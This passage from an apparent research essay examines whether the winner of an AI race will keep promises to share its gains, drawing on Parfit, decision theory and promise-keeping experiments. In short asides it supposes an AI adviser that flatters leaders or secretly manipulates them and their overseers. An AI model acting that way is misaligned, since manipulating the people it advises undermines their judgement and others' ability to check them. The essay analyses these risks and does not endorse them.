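A winner could misuse the power to cancel to escape its own promise, so capping the amount promised seems a better option. Suppose the United States and China each promise the loser only a tenth of the 10,000 units. With logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, each would value the gamble as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal. This deal provides much of the benefit of an even split, and the winner would gain only 1,000 units by breaking its promise. The cap also means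 that far fewer resources are committed before anyone has reflected, although the winner would still control the other nine-tenths.

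## Calculated reneging and changed values

A company that promised to share its gains from winning the AI race may later refuse even though its values haven't changed. It always cared about money and influence, and breaking the promise has become the better way to get them. Most of the models so far describe this kind of refusal, called calculated reneging. The company may also refuse because of value drift, meaning that it, or whoever now runs it, no longer wants what it promised.

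In the earlier example, a winning company would lose 50 by sharing its gains and only 5 by reneging. Suppose its founder would also count breaking the promise as a loss of 60. Reneging would then bring a total loss of 65, so the founder shares the gains. A successor who counts breaking the promise as a loss of only 10 would lose 15 by reneging, and so reneges. The outcome changes because the successor has different values, since the company is no more powerful than before and outsiders can punish it just as severely. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), a chapter on why people restrict their own choices, lists preference change and time inconsistency as separate reasons for doing so.

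### The Russian nobleman

If the pledger's values change, it is not obvious whether their earlier or later wishes should count. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

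Normally he could release her from her promise. Most people believe that someone who has received a promise can always waive it, whatever its wording. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when a person's judgement is clouded, such as a smoker begging for cigarettes or Odysseus listening to the Sirens. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. His wife can consider herself bound only if she believes he is no longer, in the relevant sense, the man she made the promise to. She may then feel she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband asks would betray the young man she married.

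The story depends on Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists largely of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character, which can weaken. Beck objected in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) that this view undermines the document too. If the older man is a different self, and a self can bind only itself, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has probably changed a good deal in twenty years, so her promise may bind her less. And the husband keeps many of his old memories, traits and projects, which should give him some right to release her. Parfit had already recognized part of this problem. He thought people could clearly promise to help someone's later selves, but that it was open to dispute whether they could commit their own later selves.

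A winner under new management could use the same reasoning to disown its promises. Korsgaard offers a reply in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, arguing that people have to regard themselves as one continuing agent because they have one body to act with and plans that take years to carry out. Similarly, on her account, a group of citizens who need to act together become a state by having a constitution and procedures for making decisions. A new president who takes office under the constitution therefore acts for the same state and inherits its promises. The same should be true of a company that changes its chief executive.

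It also matters who received the promise. The nobleman had promised the peasants nothing, so only his wife stood in his way. If he had promised them the land, they could have released him, but he could not have released himself by changing his mind. A winner's pledge to its partners or rivals is of this kind. New leaders may sincerely disagree with it, but they still need the other side's permission to drop it. (A pledge to all of humanity is more awkward, since nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone.)

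### How much drift a rival can tolerate

If a rival expects a new government to break its predecessor's promises, knowing that the government ought to keep them won't reassure the rival. Patell and Guest keep a state's motives fixed in their main games, but they also consider what they call a type shift, in which a restrained state turns aggressive before it gets its decisive advantage.

Let *p* be the probability of this. As in the main games, domination would cost the rival V_B and a preventive war would cost it *c*, so it holds back only if

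*p* ≤ *c*/V_B.

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, *p* can be at most 0.1. The rival may attack a state it knows is entirely sincere, just because of who might be in charge later.

Small risks add up over a long race. If a restrained state has a 2% chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk is 9.6% after five years and 11.4% after six. With these numbers, a rival would hold back if the decisive advantage were five years away but not if it were six. A rival that already has doubts can tolerate less risk of a later change. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the state is aggressive now, it would hold back only if the chance of a later change were no more than about 5%.

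However, the formula assumes that a state that turns aggressive will dominate its rival. A large enough penalty would still stop it, as in the game with tied hands, so the penalty fails after drift only if the new decision-maker would gain more from dominating than it would lose to the penalty.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the state's future leaders will see no gain in domination, a 15% chance that they will value it at 60 and a 5% chance that they will value it at 150. If the penalty is 50, there is a 20% chance that they will dominate the rival, so the rival attacks. If the penalty is 60, this chance falls to 5% and the rival holds back, although the state is as likely as before to turn aggressive. People designing a penalty should therefore plan for the worst leader who is reasonably likely to come to power. They should also prefer material penalties, because a bad reputation does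 not punish a leader who no longer cares what foreigners think.

A rival's fear of a successor can even endanger a peaceful leader. *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford, 2012) models disputes between states whose next leaders can renegotiate the settlements they inherit. If the likely successor is tougher, a rival may offer the current leader extra concessions to help them stay in office. If the likely successor is softer, the rival may attack to bring the current leader down sooner. In the model in *Wars of Succession* (Wolford, 2018), a rival may attack a leader it knows to prefer peace, because a decisive war can lock in terms that a hawkish successor would otherwise undo. A friendly American government with a hostile opposition might worry a rival in the same way, particularly if powerful AI were likely to arrive after the next election.

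### How a winner's values could change

New leaders are the most obvious source of drift. When Roosevelt died in 1945, his atomic agreements with Britain passed to a president who had not made them. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. In nondemocratic states, alliances were more likely to end early after a leader came to power with the support of different groups in society than the previous leader. In democracies, such changes had no effect. This is encouraging for promises by democratic governments, as long as their institutions still work after they win the AI race. An AI company may have few comparable institutions, and its founders or board can sometimes change its direction in a few days.

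An organization's values can also change through selection, without anyone changing their mind. As control of a leading AI company becomes more valuable, it attracts people who want power for its own sake. People who would gladly give that power away are less likely to fight hard for it.

Leaders who stay can change as well. They benefit from any argument that the world is safer in their hands, so they may examine such arguments less critically than they should. They may also become isolated, because once they no longer need investors or anyone else, they can ignore complaints and surround themselves with people who agree. Psychologists have run experiments on how power affects leaders, but none involved power close to that of an AI race winner. Patell and Guest point out that no official has ever been in such a position, and that rivals may therefore assume the worst.

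Advice from AI could speed this up. A leader may consult the same system about everything from military plans to ethics, and gradually adopt its views without noticing. If the system tends to flatter, it will strengthen opinions the leader already has. If ministers, judges and board members all rely on it, their views may shift along with the leader's, leaving nobody to object. Outsiders would find these shifts much harder to detect than a change of president.

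### Telling the two failures apart

The history of alliances suggests that both failures are common. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Changes in a state's power and in how it made policy both strongly predicted violations. One would expect a calculating state to break its word after a change in power. A change in policymaking is closer to value drift, although it can also alter what leaders can get away with.

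In a single case, the timing of the breach and the winner's other behaviour offer some clues.

| What observers can check | Calculated reneging | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the breach | Soon after penalties weaken, often under the same leaders | After the leaders or their aims change, even if penalties have not weakened |
| Promises that others can still enforce | The winner keeps them | The winner may break some of them at a loss |
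| Response to a restored penalty | The winner complies again | The winner may accept the penalty and carry on |
| Decisions where it has little to gain | Much the same as before | These change too |

A calculating winner can fake a change of heart. One check is whether it applies its new view even against its own interests. If a company says it has learned that large payments make people idle, it should be just as reluctant to pay its own shareholders. Calculated reneging and changed values can also occur together, since victory both weakens penalties and attracts ambitious successors. A leader may break a promise for gain and later sincerely believe that this was right, and restoring the old penalty may then no longer be enough.

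Calculated reneging and changed values call for different remedies. Partners who fear calculated reneging need to make the winner lose more by it, or stop the winner from becoming too strong to punish. Knowing that the current leaders are consistent doesn't help them much. Partners who fear that values will drift can ask for a shorter gap between the promise and its due date, which leaves less time for anyone to change. They can also ask that several bodies, with members chosen in different ways, agree before the winner can abandon its promise. If each of three bodies independently had a 10% chance of going bad, the chance that all three would do so would be only 0.1%, but it could be close to 10% if they all relied on the same AI adviser.

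Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials who have shown restraint throughout their careers, but concede that foreigners may not notice this restraint and that even these officials might behave differently once they had powerful AI. They also recommend continuing diplomacy, which gives rivals fresh evidence about a state's aims. Diplomacy helps more against drift than against calculated reneging, because a state that planned all along to renege can keep giving the same assurances. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that rivalries between states should end only when a rival's governing institutions change, not just its leaders' preferences. By the same logic, a prospective winner's rivals should put more trust in a reform that its next leader cannot easily reverse than in a friendly leader.

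### When a change of mind is an improvement

Many of these remedies make it harder for a winner to act on new values, but new values are sometimes better. People want to deliberate together after powerful AI arrives because they expect to learn something. Suppose the Russian nobleman had discovered by middle age that peasants who received land without tools or credit soon lost it to moneylenders. His reluctance to give the land away would then be a reason to reconsider how to help them. The young man left himself no way to find out that he was wrong, because he had declared that any later self who disagreed with him would be corrupted.

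The winner of an AI race may be calmer when it decides whether to keep its promises than it was when it made them. Companies and states make their pledges under intense pressure from rivals and investors, while the winner may have decades to think. This would reverse the traditional claim, noted by Elster (2003) in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, that people bind themselves while calm to prevent decisions in the heat of the moment. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust. The usual answer is to trust the calm one, which in an AI race may be the winner deciding later.

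Some philosophers deny that either self should simply prevail. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* treats a person facing such a decision as a collective of selves with different values. Sebo's *The Just Soul* (2014) argues that a person's day self and night self can owe each other justice, even if memory and personality connect them, and that this affects when people may bind themselves. On either view, the young nobleman should have given some weight to what the older man would want. But a winner's partners cannot learn from either view whether the winner's new values are an improvement.

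Korsgaard suggests a way to separate some good changes from bad ones. She argues that people can change drastically and remain themselves if they bring the change about, but not if somebody else imposes it, as in philosophers' stories about mad surgeons who alter people's characters. A leader who changed position after hearing open criticism would pass this test, but a leader whose AI adviser had secretly manipulated them would not. Korsgaard admits that the line is hard to draw when a person changes in response to tragedy or trauma. The test also concerns whether someone is still the same agent, not whether they have become wiser, so a leader who reasoned their way to tyranny without anyone's help would pass it.

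### Binding the procedure

Since no test reliably identifies moral learning, a winner could promise to follow a decision procedure without committing to a particular outcome. The pledge would specify who takes part, what information they receive, how they vote and how long they must wait before a decision takes effect. The winner's leaders could change their minds about anything, including how to divide the resources of space, but they would have to persuade the other participants before acting on their new views.

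This is attractive because good arguments can persuade people who have nothing to gain from them. If the winner has merely become greedy, the others have no reason to go along with it. A waiting period would also help. *Ulysses Revisited* mentions delay as one way people protect themselves from their own later choices. If an important change needed two votes five years apart, a passing enthusiasm would probably fade before the second vote, though a lasting change in values would not. Korsgaard's account of the state also fits this approach, because on her account a state can reverse its policies completely and remain the same agent if it follows its own procedures.

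However, a winner can abandon a procedure as easily as any other promise, so the procedure still needs some form of enforcement. A calculating winner would rather decide alone, and a winner whose values have drifted may have become certain that it knows the right answer and see no reason to let others vote against it. The winner might also follow every rule while using its AI to persuade, bribe or frighten the other participants, and the result would look like moral learning.

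Procedures also favor some outcomes over others. If every decision requires unanimity, anyone who prefers the status quo can block change. If only governments vote, the interests of animals and future people depend on whether some government chooses to defend them. Participants may later conclude that the rules were unjust, for example because they gave AI systems no votes or too many. They would then need to be able to amend the rules, but if they could amend all of them, they could also vote to hand everything to the winner permanently. An unamendable rule against permanent transfers of power would prevent this, but somebody would have to impose it before the deliberation began, and it would fix one moral conclusion that participants could not revise, whatever they later learned.

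## Relying on sincerity instead of enforcement

Contracts, deposits and vetoes all depend on something outside the winner that can still hurt or stop it. If the winner's advantage is so decisive that nothing can, it will keep its promises only if its leaders want to, and trusting their motives may be the only option.

Good motives also help in cases that no contract foresees. Leaders who wanted a fair shared deliberation would not look for loopholes, and they could repair the process if it turned out to exclude somebody. Enforcement also depends on trustworthy people, because somebody has to hold the deposit or design the joint enforcer.

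Some AI safety researchers are optimistic about who would win the AI race. They argue that only unusually careful and clear-headed people could build very powerful AI without losing control of it. They expect such people to see that making their current moral views permanent would be a mistake even by their own standards, just as it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made theirs permanent. The winners would therefore use their power to prevent disasters and then leave the large questions to a wider process. The researchers say most of their serious colleagues already want this.

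But the people who know how to control AI may not control the company or government they work for. An ambitious leader can hire careful engineers, or have AI systems do the safety work. A leader can also see that today's morals need improving and decide to improve them alone. And what researchers want before they have power is weak evidence of what they would do with it.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

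After winning, even a well-meaning leader may have nothing left to gain by keeping a promise. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping it would then be rational.

Parfit imagines being stranded in a desert at midnight when the only other driver stops. He promises the driver a large reward for a lift home, but can pay only on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that he won't pay once he is home, because paying will then be worse for him. The driver can tell, and leaves him behind. Parfit can't solve this by deciding to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. He would have been better off if he were someone who keeps promises even at a loss.

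*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts being left in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000 and sets the reward at $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends whatever act will have the best consequences. It always recommends refusing to pay, since paying cannot affect a ride that is already over. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a rival theory, which recommends acting as one would have committed to act beforehand, and therefore paying. In that paper's version of the story, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally good at recognizing honest promises, someone who would pay loses about $11,000 on average, and someone who wouldn't loses about $990,000.

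Most philosophers reject this reasoning in a problem with the same structure. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in one box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller sum in another. The player can see that both boxes are full, and the usual view is that taking both is rational. *Functional Decision Theory* suggests that people may favour paying the driver because that story has moral overtones. If so, a winner's behaviour could depend on whether it still sees its pledge as a promise or now sees it as a question about money.

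Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises a doubt about whether a purely self-interested leader can be sincere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The person is paid in the morning and is then free not to drink. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but someone who knows they will have no reason to drink it in the afternoon can hardly intend at midnight to do so.

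The company with a 30% chance of winning is in a similar position. It has good reason to want to be sincere about sharing its gains, but if its leaders foresee that they will prefer to keep everything, they can't intend to share. The comparison fails for leaders who care about their partners, because keeping the promise benefits those partners, whereas drinking the toxin benefits nobody.

### Becoming someone who keeps promises

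*The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) argues that self-interest gives people a reason to stop being purely self-interested. It compares an egoist with a conditional cooperator, who cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate. If people can read each other's intentions, other cooperators will work with her but not with the egoist, so she gets opportunities that the egoist never has. This holds even if she faces only one such choice in her life, so it does not depend on reputation. The cooperator's policy became known as constrained maximization.

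Gauthier calls her restraint an internal constraint because it changes how she chooses but not her options or payoffs. A penalty is an external constraint. Only an internal constraint could still hold a winner whom nobody can punish.

The argument depends on how well people can judge each other's sincerity, which Gauthier accepts is an empirical question. Suppose the partners in the earlier example help only companies they judge to be sincere. A company with a 30% chance of winning that gets help gains 5 on average if it is sincere and 18.5 if it is insincere (20 for the help, minus 30% of the 5 it would lose by reneging). Assuming the partners judge both kinds equally well, sincerity is the better strategy only if they are right more than about 79% of the time.

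Edward McClennen defended a related idea called resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even when another action would by then suit one's preferences better. The chapter *Connections* (2012) describes it as a solution for people who have trouble following their own plans because they don't evaluate options the way standard expected utility theory does. But McClennen and Gauthier also apply such reasoning to the toxin puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think being rational means following whichever way of deliberating serves a person best overall. People who stick to their plans get the million dollars, so it is rational for them to drink the toxin. By the same reasoning, a winner that got help because it planned to share its gains should share them.

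Michael Bratman also thinks that people should generally stick to their plans, and especially avoid changes they will later regret. This advice helps someone tempted to spend their retirement savings, but a winner who took everything and went unpunished might never regret it.

Critics reply that a good reason to become a certain kind of person may not be a good reason to act like one later. Parfit gives the example of two people on an island. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to enslave the other. It is rational for the slave to turn himself into someone who always ignores threats, because threatening him then becomes pointless. But the master forgets about this and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, as he is now disposed to do, and both die.

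For the same reason, Parfit denies that the benefits of being trustworthy show that it is rational to keep a promise when doing so leaves us worse off. There may be other reasons to think it is rational. It might also be best to appear trustworthy and break promises in secret. Gauthier grants that pretending can sometimes be rational, but replies that others may see through it or that the strain may be too great.

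The winner's partners care whether it will keep its promises, not whether philosophers would call doing so rational. But a leader who keeps promises only because it seems rational might be persuaded by critics of that view after winning, when the leader would also have much to gain from agreeing with them.

### A conscience that others can see

Leaders with a strong conscience don't need a theory of rationality to keep their word, because breaking it would make them feel worse than keeping it. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that such feelings can be useful even from a selfish point of view. A blush may embarrass a liar, but people known to blush when they lie can get others to trust them. Frank's model shows how tastes could develop because they commit people to actions that will later seem unattractive.

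The founder who counted a broken promise as a loss of 60 would share the gains, but this conscience persuades partners to help only if they can see it. They rarely see a leader's unguarded reactions and more often read statements edited by lawyers and publicists. Parfit speculated that cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day make everyone transparent. Even a perfect detector would show only what a leader intends now, and good motives can fade before a promise falls due.

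### What observers can learn

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a leader is sincere. A pledge that every leader would make should not change this estimate. A costly step, such as delaying a profitable product, is better evidence if sincere leaders are more likely to take it. If they do so half the time and insincere leaders do so 40% of the time, the probability of sincerity after the step is

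(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.65.

| What the observer sees | Sincere leaders who do this | Insincere leaders who do this | Probability that the leader is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| A costly step | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| A costly step that helps insincere leaders more | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| Passing a lie detector with 99% accuracy | 99% | 1% | 99% |

In the earlier game between states, the rival held back only if it was at least 85% sure that the future winner was restrained. Raising its confidence from 60% to 85% would take six steps like the one in the second row, provided each was independent evidence, but an insincere leader who has faked the first step will probably fake the others too. The third row is a real possibility because insincere leaders may have more to gain from being believed than sincere ones, as Patell and Guest's game showed.

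### When honest parties cannot prove it

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) proves a more pessimistic result. In the main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then repays or defaults. If the borrower defaults, a court gives the investor everything the borrower owns. Borrowers who own more have more to lose by defaulting, so their promises would be more credible if the investor could see what they own, but the investor can't. Li shows that all borrowers do only as well as the one who owns the least would do if the investor knew what that borrower owned. This holds even if nearly all borrowers own a lot.

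Suppose the weakest borrowers own 0.1, and 80% of borrowers own much more. All of the borrowers might offer 50% interest. The investor would then lend 0.2, and the strong borrowers would repay while the weak ones defaulted. But a strong borrower could offer slightly less than 20%. Only borrowers who mean to repay care about a lower rate, so the investor should conclude that this one will repay, and would lend almost as much as before. Once the strong borrowers switched, offering 50% would reveal that a borrower was weak, so the weak ones would copy the new offer and the same problem would arise again.

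The only stable rate is about 9%, which even the weakest borrowers would honour. At that rate, a borrower with ample assets gains about 0.083 from the loan, compared with 0.25 if the investor could see those assets.

The proof covers a single deal in which borrowers want larger loans, are more tempted to default on larger ones, and differ only in what they would lose by defaulting. It also assumes that investors interpret surprising offers using the Intuitive Criterion, which rules out any borrower who would lose by making the offer whatever the investor believed, as long as some other borrower could gain by making it. Without this rule, many other outcomes are possible, some of them better for everyone. Li notes that earlier research on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, that hidden differences in commitment do affect the terms.

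A leader's conscience fits this model if it makes reneging worse for the leader by an amount that partners can't observe. A sincere leader would then get only as much help as partners would give to the least trustworthy leader they thought possible. If that leader would lose almost nothing by reneging, partners would offer almost no help. Raising the probability of sincerity from 60% to 99% would make no difference. Li finds that disclosing information improves outcomes only if it can rule out the worst case.

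### Why good people might still be tempted

Knowing that the leaders are sincere might not be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, used to think that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power. He predicts that companies will keep AGI secret for months, leaving the crucial decisions to a tiny group whose members may have taken reckless risks. If they fear being put on trial if they give up power, they may ask their AI systems how to avoid it.

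This kind of temptation can lead even a conscientious founder to break the promise. If the founder who would lose 50 by sharing also expected sharing to lead to prosecution, a further loss of 30, keeping the promise would mean losing 80. Breaking it would mean losing 65 (60 in guilt and 5 in reputation). Partners could promise immunity, but the founder would have to trust them to keep that promise.

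Kokotajlo also came to believe that there is a real alternative in which power never becomes so concentrated, though he is not confident about any of this. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that developers trusted to build AI loyal to humanity have just as much power as developers who build AI loyal to themselves and are trusted to use it kindly.

### Using sincerity early

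Choosing leaders for their trustworthiness can help in some situations. Suppose 60% of candidates are sincere, and screening rejects 80% of the insincere ones and 20% of the sincere ones. About 86% of those who pass are then sincere, which is just enough for the rival that needed to be 85% sure. But in a negotiation like the one Li models, this screening achieves nothing, because some of the worst candidates still get through. Outsiders also seldom choose the leaders of AI companies or rival states, and the people who do may care more about ambition or loyalty than trustworthiness.

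Sincere leaders would do better to adopt binding rules before they win. A leader who means to keep a promise has little to lose from a penalty for breaking it. Kokotajlo suggests that chief executives publicly promise not to build AGI in secret, and that companies and governments adopt reporting rules that any secret project would have to break. For example, a company could give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to its internal models. It could also publish its reasons for thinking the models are safe and let employees criticize those reasons in public.

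Refusing such a rule is also evidence that a leader is insincere. Suppose 90% of sincere leaders would accept a rule and 60% of insincere ones would. If observers initially think a leader is 60% likely to be sincere, acceptance raises that probability only to about 69%, but refusal lowers it to about 27%. Some sincere leaders will still refuse, because they fear false accusations or think the rule is unwise.

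Enforcement could weaken the good faith it is meant to support. A leader who would feel guilty about breaking a promise may come to see a fine as the price of breaking it. Suppose a fine of 20 reduces the founder's guilt from 60 to 10. The total loss from reneging, including 5 in reputation, would fall from 65 to 35, and the founder would no longer share the gains. A fine of 50 would bring the loss back to 65 and restore the incentive, so weak penalties are the most dangerous. But if victory makes even a large fine trivial and the guilt does not return, the founder will renege.

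Experiments on control and trust can test how often enforcement has this effect. The risk is probably lower if the leaders propose the rules themselves, because they are then less likely to see the rules as a sign of distrust.

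## Experiments on promises, vague statements and power

Economists and psychologists have measured how often people keep promises that they could break without penalty. Most subjects are students deciding about a few dollars, so the percentages can't be applied directly to the winner of an AI race. But experiments can separate motives that lead to the same behavior, which is hard to do by watching a single company or government.

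### Promises that nobody can check

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had pairs of students in California play a game. Player A can opt out, in which case each player gets $5. If A stays in, player B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays A $12 unless it lands on one. If A gets nothing, A never learns whether B took the $14 or rolled a one.

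Even when they could not communicate, 44% of Bs rolled, although selfish Bs would never roll and As should therefore refuse to deal with them. When Bs could first write A a message, 67% rolled, and the share of pairs in which A accepted and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. In a second version, where refusing paid $7, that share rose from 8% to 31%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but did not.

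Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, which means that people dislike disappointing others. Suppose B thinks A puts the probability of a roll at τ. A then expects $10τ on average, and B feels guilt worth γ × 10τ for leaving A with nothing, where γ measures how sensitive B is. B gains $4 by not rolling, so B rolls if

10γτ > 4.

B will roll if γ is above 0.4 when B thinks A is certain of a roll, but γ has to exceed 1 if B thinks A sees only a 40% chance of one. On this account, a promise works by raising A's expectations. Bs who rolled tended to think that As expected more of them, but people often assume that others can predict what they will do, so the choice may have caused the belief.

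Why people keep promises matters for the AI race. If they do so to avoid the guilt of disappointing others, cynicism is self-fulfilling, because a winner that everyone expects to break its promises disappoints nobody by breaking them. People may also dislike breaking their word as such, in which case a promise would give the winner some reason to keep it even if nobody had believed it.

### Switching partners

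Vanberg found a way to separate these two motives. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, ran an experiment with 192 students in Germany. Each round went as follows:

1. Two students exchange short messages. Neither knows yet which of them will make the decision, and most promise to roll.
2. The computer picks one of them as the decider.
3. In half of the pairs, the computer gives the decider a new partner from another pair. The decider knows about the switch, but the partner does not.
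4. The decider can read the new partner's earlier messages, and so find out whether somebody else promised that person a roll.
5. The decider either keeps €14 and leaves the partner nothing, or takes €10 and rolls the die for the partner's €12.

Partners don't know whether a switch has happened, so someone who received a promise expects just as much after a switch as without one. If deciders only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they would treat partners who had received a promise the same whether or not a switch had happened.

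| The decider's situation | How strongly the decider thinks the partner expects a roll (0 to 1) | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Promised this partner | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promised someone else; a stranger had promised the new partner | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promised someone else; nobody had promised the new partner | 0.62 | 52% |
| Promised nobody; kept the same partner | 0.60 | 52% |

All deciders in the top two rows had made a promise, and chance determined who was switched, so the fall from 73% to 54% cannot be due to more honest people making more promises. The difference between the two groups' beliefs was not statistically significant. A stranger's promise clearly raised what deciders thought their partners expected, but it made almost no difference to what the deciders did. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

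Other evidence is mixed. When researchers told people what their partners really expected, their generosity hardly varied with what they were told, which fits Vanberg's conclusion. But in *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) found that behaviour was much the same whether Bs could send only a bare promise, with no words of their own, or no message. They interpreted their results as mainly supporting guilt aversion. A formulaic pledge may therefore do little to bind the person who signs it.

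The wish to keep one's word is encouraging if no one can punish the winner of the AI race, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's power. It doesn't seem to depend on being watched either. When researchers repeated the California game and hid each person's choice even from the experimenters, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

However, deciders in Vanberg's experiment acted on this wish only when they had made the promise to their partner themselves. When a stranger had made it, they behaved as if nobody had promised anything. A new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge is in roughly the same position. The comparison is imperfect, since the students did not belong to a common organisation whose word they might have felt bound to keep. A pledge to all of humanity may also create less of a personal obligation than a message to one other student.

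The students acted alone, whereas a company's decision usually involves several people. Suppose each of five directors independently has a 73% chance of wanting to keep a promise. If a majority decides, the company has about an 87% chance of keeping it. If any one director can release the company from the promise, the chance falls to about 21%. Real directors influence each other, so a persuasive chief executive could make the actual chance very different from either figure.

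The stakes were tiny too. A decider gained €4 by breaking a promise, and 27% of those who still had their original partner broke theirs.

### Deniable promises for larger prizes

Researchers have used the British television show Golden Balls to study larger stakes. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, the stealer takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports that the jackpots averaged over $20,000. Stealing never pays less than splitting, yet contestants chose to split 53% of the time, a figure that *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) compares with the choices of language models. Contestants split less often when the jackpot was larger.

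Before choosing, the contestants talk, and nearly all of them suggest that they will split. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, examined whether the wording gives the liars away. They sorted statements by whether the speaker explicitly said "split" and whether the statement depended on what the other person would do. These invented examples show the four types:

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
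|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will split." | "I will split if you will." |
| Implicit | "I'm not a greedy person." | "If we trust each other, we both go home happy." |

Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to split. Turmunkh (2017), in *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas*, suggests that lying is less unpleasant if the speaker can later reinterpret the lie as true. A contestant who says "I'm not a greedy person" and then steals can claim that the statement was true and that they stole out of fear that the other would, whereas stealing after saying "I will split" makes the statement false whatever the motive.

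This is some reason to prefer explicit pledges from AI companies and governments to vague ones. But the study shows only that wording helps to predict behaviour. Making a contestant who planned to steal say "I will split" would not make them honest. Contestants also speak for themselves with little time to prepare, whereas a company's lawyers may make a sincere pledge vague to avoid lawsuits, or an insincere one explicit because they know what listeners want to hear.

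Conditions are not always a bad sign, either. On the show, both contestants choose at the same moment and never play again, so "I will split if you will" commits the speaker to nothing that anyone could check. But when people deal with each other repeatedly, a conditional promise can be a workable plan. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with chat, including games between people and AI systems. Players who had discussed a conditional rule for cooperating followed it in 94–98% of cases. An AI company's promise to pause if its rivals pause could be of this sort, provided the company can see what they do and respond.

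Threats were much less reliable in the same experiment. Players who had threatened to punish a defection did so only about half the time when their partner defected. This supports the worry that partners of a prospective winner will overlook its early violations, even while they can still respond.

The effect of the jackpot's size is discouraging because winning the AI race would be worth far more than any jackpot. If people place a fixed value on a clear conscience, a large enough prize outweighs it. However, contestants are usually strangers who will never meet again, whereas the winner of the AI race may have worked with its partners for years.

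### Power over other people's pay

Contestants on the show have equal power, but in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when one person decides everything. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 162 business students in Switzerland to lead one or three followers, who had no say. Every leader could choose a standard division of money, a more equal one, or a selfish one that gained the leader 50 points and took 60 from the followers in total. Half of the leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and took 180 from the followers.

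With one follower and three options, leaders had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. This rose to 61% with more followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do and told everyone the result. About 81% chose the standard division, 16% the more equal one, and 3% the selfish one. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, starting with one follower. After five decisions, 72 leaders received two more followers, and after another five, they could also choose the very selfish option. The rest kept one follower and the same options throughout.

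Among the leaders who had not endorsed selfishness at the start, 47% of those with constant power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The leaders earned $59 on average and up to $98, which were not trivial sums for students.

Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. If that holds at larger scales, choosing a trustworthy person to lead an AI company gives less protection than that person's record suggests, because they built the record when they had less power.

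The experiment has a weakness as a test of whether power corrupts. With one follower, the selfish choice means that person loses 60 points. With three, each loses 20, so leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person. The fourth option also gave leaders a larger temptation as well as more freedom. An AI race winner would face both changes, since it could gain a great deal by taking a little from each of billions of people. But it would be unclear whether power had changed its leaders' characters or only their options.

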